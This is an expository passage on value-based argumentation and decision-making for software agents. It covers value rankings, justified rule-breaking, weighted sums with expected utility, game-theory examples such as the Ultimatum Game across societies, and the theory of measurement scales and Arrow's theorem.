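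Whose ranking counts depends on the kind of conversation. A speaker who wants to persuade a listener has to use arguments that succeed under the listener's ranking, or change that ranking first. When a group deliberates about what to do together, nobody's ranking has priority, and the group has to look for one that everyone can accept. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) offers ways to measure partial agreement between agents with different rankings.

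### Acceptable rankings and justified rule-breaking

An agent could apply these methods with a monstrous ranking of values. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil use Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper to discuss what would make a ranking morally acceptable. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves.

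Bench-Capon and Modgil take up an earlier suggestion that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others. If the ant refuses to share its food because it wants to enjoy the food itself, it ranks its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, so it ought to share. But refusing could also promote justice, since the grasshopper knew winter was coming and meant to live off the ant's work. A society may need to punish idleness to keep people working, and ranking justice above mercy is easier to defend than ranking pleasure above life. Whether the refusal passes the test therefore depends on which value the designer says it promotes, and an agent with a respectable ranking could justify almost anything if its actions were labelled in a self-serving way.

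Bench-Capon and Modgil propose taking rankings from court decisions and from the stories a society uses to teach morals. One program, AGATHA, searches for the ranking that best explains a set of legal cases. They prefer this approach to learning norms from large datasets because such methods find what usually happens, whereas a single precedent can establish an important exception. But courts and stories reveal which rankings people have held, and these may be bad ones. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention that Victorian England transported people to penal colonies for stealing food. Stories also conflict. The ant in the fable turns the grasshopper away, but the father in the parable of the prodigal son is in much the same position and welcomes his son home. They accept that several rankings may be morally permissible, and suggest that some variety among agents could be useful.

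An agent that knows why a norm exists can recognise when to break it. Designers of software agents usually enforce norms either by making the forbidden actions impossible or by giving the agent rules, often with penalties. Bollards that keep vehicles out of a park are an example of the first method. They protect the people in the park, but they also block an ambulance if someone there has a heart attack. With a rule and a penalty instead, the ambulance driver could still enter but would have a reason not to.

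Bench-Capon and Modgil work through a more ordinary case, in which a British driver finds a stationary obstacle in the left-hand lane. The law requires driving on the left, which promotes both safety and progress. The driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, and an oncoming driver has the same five options, so there are 25 joint actions. Continuing or slowing down ends in a collision with the obstacle. Stopping is safe but sacrifices progress. Changing lane works if the oncoming driver stops but causes a head-on crash if that driver continues. Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians.

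A driver who ranks safety above progress will therefore stop and obey the law while a car is coming. Once the road is clear, changing lane promotes progress without demoting anyone's safety, so the driver should break the law. The values also determine how the driver should break it, which is by changing lane rather than mounting the pavement.

This handles exceptions that nobody wrote into the norm, but the agent still needs a model that includes the relevant facts. The model in the road example contains the obstacle, the oncoming car and the pedestrians because its designers added them by hand. If a model of the park has no state in which someone has a heart attack, the agent has no argument for letting the ambulance in. The difficulty shifts from foreseeing every exception to recognising the situation, which may be easier but is far from solved. An agent that can excuse itself from a rule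 can also do so because of a mistaken belief, so whoever deploys it has to decide for which rules that risk is acceptable.

### Arguments that serve several values

Bench-Capon's framework gives each argument exactly one value, but people often have several reasons for the same action. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let an argument promote any number of values. A ranking of values then no longer translates directly into a ranking of arguments. If "health outranks enjoyment" meant that every argument for health beats every argument for enjoyment, an argument for a pleasant walk would have to beat itself, because it promotes both. Kaci and van der Torre treat the statement as a comparison between two sets of arguments, distinguish several ways to read that comparison, and use default assumptions to derive the most likely order of the individual arguments.

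*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* gives a simpler rule, under which an attack fails if the target promotes at least one value that outranks every value promoted by the attacker. An attack on the walk would fail if the attacking argument promotes only enjoyment. But only the highest-ranked value of each argument matters, so a plan that serves health, friendship and thrift is no stronger than one that serves health alone.

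### When a trivial gain wins

The same limitation affects arguments with a single value. A care robot that ranks health above desire will serve a meal that is one point healthier even if the user would enjoy another meal 20 points more. The size of the difference in enjoyment doesn't matter, because an argument based on desire can never defeat one based on health. Philosophers call this strict ordering lexical priority.

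*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) applies a value-based framework to a dispute over whether a customer was careless with login credentials. The paper mentions as an interesting feature that the ranking reveals the preferred party from the start, before anyone has considered all the arguments. This is worrying for a court, because an argument with the top-ranked value can lose only to another argument with that value, however strong the other arguments are.

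Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, describe precisely what a ranking of values can't express. They observe that an argument about safety may defeat one about cost during an incident but not during routine planning. Two rankings, one for each situation, could reproduce this. But a ranking compares values, not individual arguments, so if two safety arguments each attack a cost argument, either both attacks succeed or both fail. A ranking therefore can't let the risk of an explosion override the budget without letting a loose handrail override it too.

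Sadowski and Chudziak then generated small frameworks at random and tested how often rankings could reproduce the pattern of successful and failed attacks. Rankings could do so in 55 per cent of cases with three arguments and one situation, but in only 0.003 per cent with five arguments and two situations. Real disputes are not random, as they stress, so these figures don't measure how often the problem would occur in practice. But a designer can't assume that a suitable ranking always exists.

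One remedy is to divide a value into grades. The farmer with the dog, the chicken and the seeds already had two kinds of progress, and the robot could likewise have "serious harm to health" at the top of its ranking and "slight benefit to health" near the bottom. This works well when a value has an obvious threshold, but it becomes unwieldy when many values need grades. Four values can be ranked in 24 ways. Dividing each into three grades makes twelve values, which can be ranked in 369,600 ways even if each value's grades stay in their natural order. The designer also has to decide how much harm is serious, and the ranking was supposed to avoid such judgements about extent.

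Thresholds can also screen premises and rules before agents build arguments from them. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024) does this in ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments from premises and rules instead of treating them as indivisible. Each agent scores a proposition on each value and sets a minimum score for that value. An agent with minimums of 1 and 3 for two values rejects a proposition that scores 2 on both, and a higher score on the first value would not change that. The agent then discards the rejected premise, along with any defeasible rule (a rule that allows exceptions) that uses it, and adds the premise's negation.

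In one of their examples, a conclusion c follows from d, and also from a and b together. An agent that rejects d can still reach c by the second route, so two agents with different values can accept the same conclusion for different reasons. This is more informative than a ranking of finished arguments because it explains how the agents came to have different arguments. It also keeps out propositions that barely serve an important value. But adding the negation of d is risky if d is a factual claim, because the agent then argues that d is false because d conflicts with its values. The special value of truth was meant to prevent this wishful thinking. Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms from the screening, so a designer can protect facts that are already beyond dispute, but not other facts, by entering them as axioms.

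Modgil and Bench-Capon suggest that when two arguments promote the same value, the degree to which each promotes it should count. At present, each argument defeats the other even if one is for saving a thousand lives and the other for saving one. If degrees counted, the first could resist the attack because it promotes life more. This would improve comparisons within a single value, but the robot would still prefer a slightly healthier meal to a much more enjoyable one.

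Some evidence suggests that people think in degrees. In the first experiment in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, 64 undergraduates in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, read about Martina, a diabetic who loses her insulin in an accident and takes some from an acquaintance's empty house. They then judged four arguments about life, property and whether Martina has to replace what she took. Across four experiments, people accepted arguments according to how important they thought the values were, regardless of which arguments they thought attacked or defeated others. They often saw one argument as promoting several values with different strengths. They rarely accepted an argument under every ranking of the values, as objective acceptance would require, and some adjusted the importance of the values to suit the conclusion they already favoured.

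The participants were students, and Bench-Capon's framework is mainly a proposal for how to reason, so people who ignore a good counterargument don't refute it. But the finding about strengths is harder to dismiss, because a ranking has no place for the information that these people were using. The experimenters propose to include it by calculating the strength of each argument X:

strength(X) = Σ_v v(X) × importance(v)

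Here v(X) is the degree to which X promotes the value v, and the sum is over all the values. An attack fails only if its target is stronger than the attacker. If health is ten times as important as desire, one extra point of health adds 10 to an argument's strength and 20 extra points of desire add 20, so the robot serves the more enjoyable meal. To make this choice, the robot needs to know the factor of ten, which a ranking can't provide.

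## Choosing by a weighted sum of values

A care robot that knows how each meal will affect health and desire can order the one with the highest weighted sum. The choice is harder for the two trains approaching the tunnel, because the effect of moving depends on whether the other train moves too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018) extends the weighted sum to such cases by combining it with probabilities.

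### From weights to expected utility

The agent's preferences are a set of pairs, one for each value:

O = {⟨v₀, w₀⟩, ⟨v₁, w₁⟩, …, ⟨vₙ, wₙ⟩}

Here wᵢ is the weight of value vᵢ. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, describe the weights as a "common currency". The most important value gets a weight of 1, and the agent weights the others relative to it. A weight of 0 means that the agent does not care about the value but knows that other people do. The model simply assumes that these relative weights are meaningful.

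The agent also needs an extent eᵢ for each value under each joint action. The utility of a joint action j is then the weighted sum:

u(j) = e₀w₀ + e₁w₁ + … + eₙwₙ

The labels in an AATS+V (the transition diagram with a plus or minus for each value) show only whether a transition promotes or demotes each value, so the designer has to specify by how much.

An action α usually belongs to several joint actions, since the other agents may respond in different ways. The agent considers two of them: j₀, the one it hopes for, and j_w, the one with the lowest utility. If p is the probability that α leads to j₀, the expected utility of α is:

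eu(α) = p × u(j₀) + (1 − p) × u(j_w)

The agent therefore assumes that if it doesn't get the response it wants, it will get the worst one. The true expected utility can't be lower than this figure, because every other response is at least as good as the worst.

### Why the agent needs no model of other people's values

In the 2007 approach, an agent chose a desirable joint action and then argued for its own part in it. For example, a player might argue for cooperating because both players gain if both cooperate. One objection is that the other player might not cooperate. To answer it, the agent had to work out how all the other agents who could affect the outcome saw the situation, how they ranked the values, and what they expected in return. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that agents who simply assume everyone else is like them tend to do badly.

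In *A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*, Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne choose actions without modelling the other agents or using probabilities. In their example, a head of department can afford to send two of three students to conferences. One student has a paper ready, and the head can ask the other two to write one, though they may fail. With the department's esteem ranked first, followed by publication, experience and happiness, the method's choice is to send the student with the paper and ask the others to write. This assumes that the students will probably finish their papers. Nawab and colleagues suggest that sending one student first might discourage another from writing, but they leave calculating such probabilities to future work.

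The 2018 model represents all this uncertainty as a probability, p. The agent calculates the expected utility of each action for every value of p from 0 to 1. If the same action is best throughout, the agent does not need to predict what the others will do. Otherwise, the calculation gives the value of p at which the best action changes, and the agent only has to judge whether p is above or below it. Past behaviour can help with that judgement. For the Ultimatum Game, Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a meta-analysis of 37 papers in which the second player rejected 16 per cent of offers on average.

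The agent can still care about other people by giving weight to another player's money or contentment. To weigh contentment, it needs some idea of what makes that player content. But the agent uses its own weights, and it doesn't have to work out how the other player will reach a decision.

Adding other agents makes the model larger, since n agents who each have m possible actions have mⁿ joint actions between them. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reduce the number by merging all the joint actions in which the deciding agent does the same thing and reaches the same state. For example, if a few people avoid tax, public services survive, whichever people they are. The number of people can still change the probabilities. If each respondent to a fair offer independently rejects it with a probability of one in six, the chance that a majority of three respondents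 accepts is 93 per cent, but the chance that all three accept is only 58 per cent.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator nothing. A player who cares only about money should defect, since this pays 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. In experiments, people don't always defect.

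A player who defects is sure of at least 1, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon use mutual defection as the baseline and count only the difference from it. Mutual cooperation promotes each player's money to extent 2. A lone defector gains 4, and a lone cooperator loses 1. Suppose a player gives her own money a weight of 1 and the other player's money a weight of w. Her utilities are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
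|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 + 2w | 4w − 1 |
| She defects | 4 − w | 0 |

If the other player defects, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, so it is worthwhile if w is above 1/4. If the other player cooperates, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 2/3. Defection therefore dominates (is at least as good whatever the other player does) when w is at most 1/4, and cooperation dominates when w is at least 2/3.

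Between these limits, the best action depends on the probability p that the other player cooperates:

eu(cooperate) = p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(4w − 1)

eu(defect) = p(4 − w)

eu(cooperate) − eu(defect) = (4w − 1) − p(w + 1)

Cooperating is better when this difference is positive, that is, when p is below (4w − 1)/(w + 1). If she cares half as much about the other player's money as about her own (w = 0.5), the threshold is about 0.67.

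So she should cooperate if she expects the other player to defect, and defect if she is confident that the other player will cooperate. The arithmetic is right, because she gives up less, and the other player gains more, when she cooperates with a defector. But it is a strange way to treat people, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that it would normally suit only special relationships, such as a parent's with a child. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports nearly the opposite from experiments, where many people reward those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

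Atkinson and Bench-Capon add the value of avoiding guilt, which a player demotes by defecting against someone who cooperates. If this value has a weight of 1 and w stays at 0.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 2.5 instead of 3.5, while cooperating yields 3. Cooperating was already better against a defector, by 1 to 0, so it is now better whatever the other player does.

Guilt alone could not have produced this result, because a player who defects against another defector has nothing to feel guilty about. If a player gives the other's money no weight and guilt a weight of 3, cooperating with a cooperator yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Against a defector, cooperating still yields 1 less than defecting, so this player should cooperate only if p is above 0.5.

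The model's third value, besides money and guilt, is self-esteem, which suffers when a player cooperates with a defector and feels that she should have known better. If w is 0.5, guilt has a weight of 1 and self-esteem a weight of 2, cooperating is better by 0.5 against a cooperator and worse by 1 against a defector. The crossover is again at 0.67, but now the player should cooperate when p is above it. This looks much more like ordinary reciprocity. With the extra values, a modeller can produce either pattern by choosing the weights.

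The extents matter as much as the weights. *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, an earlier conference paper by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, defined utility without extents. An agent added the weights of the values that a joint action promoted and subtracted the weights of those it demoted, although the paper's worked example already used the sizes of the payoffs. Applied literally with w at 0.5, that definition gives 1.5 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector. The player should then cooperate when p is above one third. With the extents included, she should cooperate when p is below two thirds, so leaving them out reverses the advice.

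### Turning the numbers into arguments

Atkinson and Bench-Capon express the results as argumentation schemes because two people who disagree about a decision need more than a table of utilities. An adviser could use a scheme to persuade a player, or two members of a team could use one to decide together. The schemes share four premises: the values that count, their weights, the joint actions that include the recommended action, and the expected utility of that action for each value of p. A fifth premise gives the reason for acting.

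| Scheme | Reason for doing the action | Supports cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Its expected utility is at least as high as any alternative's for every p | w is at least 2/3 |
| Positive expected utility | Its expected utility is never below zero | w is at least 1/4 |
| Probability of cooperation | Its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's on one side of the crossover | p is at most (4w − 1)/(w + 1) |

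The argument from positive expected utility is the weakest, because it can support an action even when a better one is available. At w = 0.5 it supports both cooperating, which yields 3 or 1, and defecting, which yields 3.5 or 0. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use it mainly to answer objections. A player who wants to cooperate for another reason, perhaps because it makes a later action possible, can reply that cooperating will leave her no worse off than the baseline.

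The argument from positive expected utility is also the only one of these arguments that depends on the choice of baseline. If the designer measured money from 0 instead of 1, each player's money would count for 1 more in every outcome, so all four utilities would rise by 1 + w. The differences between them would stay the same, and so would the limits for dominance and the crossover. But cooperating would yield 3 + 3w or 5w, which is never negative, so the argument would support cooperation even for a player who cares only about her own money. With mutual cooperation as the baseline and w at 0.5, cooperating would yield 0 or −2, and the argument would fail.

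Opponents can ask whether an argument includes irrelevant values, omits relevant ones, or gives any value too much or too little weight. For the argument from the probability of cooperation, they can also ask whether p is on the required side of the crossover. They can't challenge the extents at this stage, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat these as fixed by the payoffs and the same for everyone. This assumption is reasonable for money in a laboratory game, but much less so for guilt.

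In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, an adviser called White recommends defection because it always makes the player more money. Black objects that White has left out the other player's money, gives it a weight of 0.5, and recommends cooperation if p is below 0.67. White can reply that there is no reason to care about the other player, argue that p is higher, or add self-esteem as a value with a weight of 1, which makes defection dominant again.

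Atkinson and Bench-Capon think White should question the weight of 0.5 instead, because this shows how little concern for the other player is enough to justify cooperating. They say that White must lower the weight to 0.2 to make defection dominant again, and that with any higher weight cooperation is better for some values of p, the probability that the other player cooperates. The algebra gives 0.25, which White also uses later in the discussion. If the two compromise on 0.35, the crossover falls to about 0.30, and White only has to show that p is higher than that. Black can also refuse to compromise, keep the weight for the other player's money at 0.5, and add guilt with a weight of 0.5. Cooperation is then better for every p below 1 and ties with defection when p is 1.

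As with rankings, a group deciding together has to find weights everyone can accept, but its members may not have to agree on exact numbers. For example, if they all think the other player has at most a 20 per cent chance of cooperating, every member who gives that player's money a weight of 0.32 or more will favour cooperation.

### When the worst case is misleading

In both of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's games, each action has only two possible outcomes, so the worst outcome is the only alternative to the one the agent wants, and the formula gives the exact expected utility. With three or more outcomes, it gives only a lower bound. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call this bound "safe", and it never overstates an action's expected utility if p is correct. But comparing the lower bounds of two actions can still rank them wrongly, because one bound may be close to the action's expected utility and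 the other far below it.

Suppose the care robot needs someone to collect a prescription and can either book a courier or ask a neighbour. The courier always delivers, for a utility of 4. The neighbour may go at once (utility 10), go after lunch (8) or forget (−10), with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The true expected utility of asking the neighbour is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 7.2. But the formula treats any outcome other than going at once as forgetting, so it gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, and the robot books the courier.

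The formula also gives the wrong crossover, since it implies that the robot should ask the neighbour only if the probability of an immediate trip is above 0.7. If going after lunch stays four times as likely as forgetting, the true expected utility of asking is never below 4.4, so asking the neighbour is always the better choice.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that an agent could calculate the exact figure if it knew the probability of every outcome, but they say it rarely knows these probabilities. A rough estimate may still be better than using the worst case. A wish to be careful does not justify the formula either, since the utility of −10 should already reflect how bad it would be to miss the medicine.

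### The Ultimatum Game in seven societies

In the Ultimatum Game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the proposer six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, generosity and equality. They divide the possible offers into four kinds.

| Offer | Effect on the proposer's values if the respondent accepts | Effect if the respondent refuses |
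|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | + both players' money, generosity, respondent's contentment; − equality | + generosity; − own money, own contentment |
| Equal (50%) | + both players' money, generosity, respondent's contentment | + generosity; − own money, own contentment |
| Fair (35% to just under 50%) | + both players' money; − equality | − own money |
| Low (under 35%) | + both players' money, own contentment; − equality, respondent's contentment | − own money, own contentment |

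Atkinson and Bench-Capon then try different sets of weights. One proposer gives her own money a weight of 1, the respondent's money 0.3, generosity 0.7 and the respondent's contentment 0.5. Her best choice is an equal offer if the probability of acceptance is below 0.5 and a low offer if it is higher. An equal offer promotes generosity even if the respondent refuses it, so she gives up little by making one when she expects a refusal anyway. In the conference paper, where fair offers began at 40 per cent, the best choice for the same weights changed at 0.6. Atkinson and Bench-Capon don't publish the extents behind these results, so readers can't recalculate them.

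The comparison also uses a single probability of acceptance for all four offers. This suits the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player knows the other's choice, but a respondent in the Ultimatum Game sees the offer first and may well be more likely to refuse a low one. In the model, a proposer who cares only about her own money should always make a low offer. But if respondents accept an offer of 20 per cent half the time and an equal offer every time, she keeps an average of 40 per cent of the money with the low offer and 50 per cent with the equal one.

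To test the model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the experiments of Henrich and colleagues, whose field researchers ran games in 15 small-scale societies. The amount at stake was worth a day or two's wages, and the players were usually anonymous. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. Two features of a society's economy, how much people gain from working together and how much they rely on markets, explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups.

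Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these features into weights. They give generosity a high weight for the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews, and give the respondent's contentment a high weight for the Orma of Kenya, who trade a lot. The Machiguenga of Peru cooperate little outside the family, so the only value in their profile is their own money.

The other profiles are based on descriptions of particular customs. Ache hunters in Paraguay leave their catch at the edge of the camp for others to find and share. Hadza hunters in Tanzania also share meat, but many try to avoid it and do so only because they fear gossip and exclusion. The two profiles differ only in the weight for generosity, which is 1 for the Ache and 0 for the Hadza. Among the Gnau and Au of Papua New Guinea, accepting a gift creates an obligation to the giver, so people often refuse large ones. Atkinson and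 Bench-Capon represent this with a high weight for the proposer's own contentment.

| Society | Weights above zero | Offer in the model | Most common actual offer | Average actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | Own money 0.3, generosity 1 | Equal | 50% | 58% |
| Orma | Own money 0.3, respondent's contentment 1 | Equal | 50% | 44% |
| Machiguenga | Own money 0.3 | Low | 15% and 25% | 26% |
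| Ache | Own money 1, respondent's money 0.8, generosity 1, equality 0.5 | Equal | 50% and 40% | 51% |
| Hadza | Own money 1, respondent's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | Equal if acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one | 40% and 27% |
| Gnau and Au | Own money 0.5, own contentment 1 | Fair if acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 40% (Gnau), 30% (Au) | 38% and 43% |

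For each of the first four societies, the model matches the most common offer, or one of them where there are two. It matches the other players' offers less well. Among the Lamelara, 63 per cent of players offered exactly half, but the average offer was 58 per cent, so the others must have offered about 70 per cent on average. Under the profile, players have no reason to offer that much.

The Hadza, Gnau and Au are a harder test because the model's output depends on how likely respondents are to accept. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the rejection rate for low offers to explain the Hadza offers, but the rate for all offers to explain those of the Gnau and Au. Applying each measure to all four groups makes the model look worse.

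| Group | Accepted, all offers | Model's offer | Accepted, offers up to 20% | Model's offer | Most common actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, large camp | 21 of 26 | Low | 1 of 5 | Equal | Equal (50%) |
| Hadza, small camp | 21 of 29 | Low | 11 of 16 | Low | Low (20%) |
| Gnau | 15 of 25 | Low | 3 of 6 | Low | Fair (40%) |
| Au | 22 of 30 | Low | 0 of 1 | Fair | Low (30%) |

The model is right about two groups on each measure and wrong about the Gnau on both. The Gnau accepted 60 per cent of offers, well above the crossover of 0.4, so the model recommends a low offer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon still count the Gnau as a success because the group had a high rejection rate and made fair offers. They also see a shift towards low offers in the Au, whose most common offer was lower, but the average Au offer was higher than the average Gnau offer.

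Some of these numbers come from a handful of offers, so they don't refute the model. They couldn't have confirmed it either, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after reading about the societies and their offers. They describe the profiles as "reflecting our opinions" of each society's values. With six weights to adjust and only four kinds of offer to match, a good fit is easy to find, and it shows only that the model can represent these differences between societies, not that it can predict them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose a better test, which is to measure players' values with a questionnaire before the game.

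Self-interest may also be a simpler explanation for some offers. Henrich and colleagues report that university students' offers are generally consistent with making as much money as possible, given how often respondents refuse low offers. Hadza proposers came close to this too, so explaining their offers may not require a weight of 0.8 for the respondent's money. Self-interest doesn't explain the other groups' average offers, which were above the most profitable level, in most cases substantially. Ache respondents, for example, rejected nothing, but proposers still offered half on average.

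In *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) compared simulated players with 5,950 human demands and replies. Some agents weighted wealth against fairness, some followed norms they inferred from how other players behaved, and some were self-interested and learned from experience. A mix of value-following and norm-following agents came within the statistical margin of the human averages more often than the alternatives, but it failed to reproduce how human respondents changed over ten rounds. These results support including values in a model but not relying on them alone.

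The result also depends on how extents grow with money. Suppose wealth rises in direct proportion to the proposer's share, and fairness falls in direct proportion to the distance from an equal split. Above half, the weighted sum then rises or falls in a straight line, so a proposer should keep either half or everything, depending on the weights. The Gnau's most common offer of 40 per cent would never be the single best choice. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) makes each extra unit of money count for less than the one before it, so the best choice can fall between half and everything.

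Even if a model matched people's offers perfectly, that wouldn't reveal their weights. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' model, a simulated proposer takes a weighted average of the demand its values favour and the demand it treats as normal. With equal weights, a proposer whose values favour keeping 700 out of 1,000 demands 600 if the norm is 500. A proposer that ignores the norm and whose values favour 600 also demands 600.

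## What a weight measures and when values may be added

A weight multiplies an extent, which is measured in units, so weights mean nothing until somebody chooses those units. If a designer gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, those numbers alone don't make efficiency twice as important. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a driver choosing between two routes.

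### A change of unit

Route 1 goes through the city centre. It is short, but the car burns a lot of fuel in traffic. Route 2 follows the highway, which takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. Each value first needs a grounding, a rule that gives it a measurable meaning in this domain. Efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel consumption, and both scores are negative because using less time or fuel is better.

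| | Efficiency (weight 2) | Sustainability (weight 1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Route 1, fuel in a larger unit | −1.8 | −1.0 | −4.6 |
| Route 2, fuel in a larger unit | −2.1 | −0.6 | −4.8 |

With the original numbers, the driver takes route 2. If the designer then measures fuel in a unit twice as large, every sustainability score halves and the driver takes route 1, even though the roads, the car and the driver haven't changed.

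Route 2 takes 0.3 more units of time and saves 0.8 units of fuel. With weights of 2 for time and 1 for sustainability, one unit of time is worth two units of fuel, so the lost time is worth 0.6 units of fuel and Route 2 is the better choice. If fuel is measured in a unit twice as large, the saving is only 0.4, but the same weights still make the lost time worth 0.6, so Route 2 becomes the worse choice. To describe the same driver, the designer has to double the weight for sustainability. In general, a designer who multiplies the extents for a value by some number has to divide its weight by that number.

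The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate. It gives the number of units of one value that make up for the loss of one unit of the other. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 lead to the same choices as 2 and 1.

Decision analysts often score each feature of an option from 0 for the worst available level to 100 for the best, so the size of a point depends on the options. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) describes an apartment hunter who values saving $20 in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If $20 is 10 points on the rent scale and 10 miles is 50 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the apartments are all between 5 and 15 miles from work, those 10 miles become 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight. In both cases the person would pay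 $2 to live a mile closer.

A rating of importance, such as 6 out of 7 for health on Schwartz's scale, is not yet a weight, because it doesn't refer to any amount of health. The questionnaire that Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose for players of the Ultimatum Game would have the same problem unless it included a question about how much money a player would give up for a more equal split.

### Scales, and what each rule has to compare

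A weighted sum requires scores that measure more than the order of the values. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful. If a dietitian grades three meals as poor, fair and good, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 50. On an interval scale, the differences are meaningful too, but the zero point is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, zero means none at all, so a journey of 40 minutes is twice as long as one of 20.

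| Rule | What it compares within a value | What it compares across values |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an option if another is better on one value and no worse on the rest | Order | Nothing |
| Rank the values and let the highest one that differs decide | Order | Which value comes first |
| Choose the option whose lowest score is highest | Order | Levels, such as whether this much health is worse than that much enjoyment |
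| Weighted sum | Size of differences | Units |
| Weighted product | Ratios | Percentage changes |

The weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For the two routes, this means squaring the travel time and multiplying it by the fuel. The driver takes the route with the lower product, which is route 2, at 5.29 against 6.48 for route 1. Halving the fuel figures halves both products, so the choice is the same whatever the unit. But the rule only works for positive scores measured from a true zero, and the extents in a value-based model are often negative or measured from an arbitrary baseline.

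Comparing options by weighted sum doesn't require a true zero, since adding 5 to every option's health score leaves the comparison unchanged. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's argument from positive expected utility does require one, so its result in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the choice of baseline.

### If the designer has only orderings

Suppose the designer knows only how each value orders the options and wants a rule that combines these orderings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the preferences of voters, and it applies equally to values. It assumes at least three options, a finite number of values and three conditions:

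- The rule works for every possible combination of orderings, and always produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, possibly with ties.
- If one option is better than another on every value, the rule ranks it higher.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each value orders those two.

Under these conditions, one value decides every comparison in which it favours one of the options. A care robot that puts health first is an example. A designer who has only orderings to work from and accepts the three conditions can't avoid strict priority, even though it looks like a crude way to use a ranking of values.

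The proof for two values is short. Suppose soup is healthier than pie, pie is more enjoyable, and the rule puts soup first. (If it puts pie first, the same argument works with the values exchanged.) Now add a salad that is worse than the pie on both values but more enjoyable than the soup. The rule must put pie above salad, so it must also put soup above salad, although soup is better only on health. By the third condition, the rule then ranks soup and salad by health whenever the two values rank them differently. Repeating the step with other meals extends this to every pair. A tie between soup and pie is impossible, because the rule would still have to put soup above salad, and the same reasoning would then put soup above pie.

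The usual solution is to drop the third condition. A robot could give each meal 2 points for coming first on a value, 1 for second and 0 for third. Suppose the salad is second on health and last on enjoyment. Soup then gets 3 points and pie gets 2. If the salad is instead last on health and second on enjoyment, pie gets 3 and soup gets 2. The robot's choice changes from soup to pie because the salad's rankings changed, even though soup still beats pie on health, pie still beats soup on enjoyment, and the salad has the lowest total in both cases.

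The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when every value is scored on an interval scale, if nobody can compare the units of different values. With a free choice of unit and zero point, a designer can turn health scores of 60 and 50 into 100 and 0, or into any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that compares two options at a time and gives the same answer after every such change can use only the order of their scores on each value. The weighted sum avoids the theorem because its weights fix the units relative to each other.

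### When a sum is appropriate under certainty

Even with the units settled, a person's preferences may not fit a sum. Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that studies choices with several measurable features, gives the conditions under which they do. The sum has this form:

u(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on the i-th value, such as 40 minutes of travel, and vᵢ converts that level into an extent. The function vᵢ can be curved, so a fifth beer can add less happiness than the first. But in the sum, the effect of one value can't depend on the level of another.

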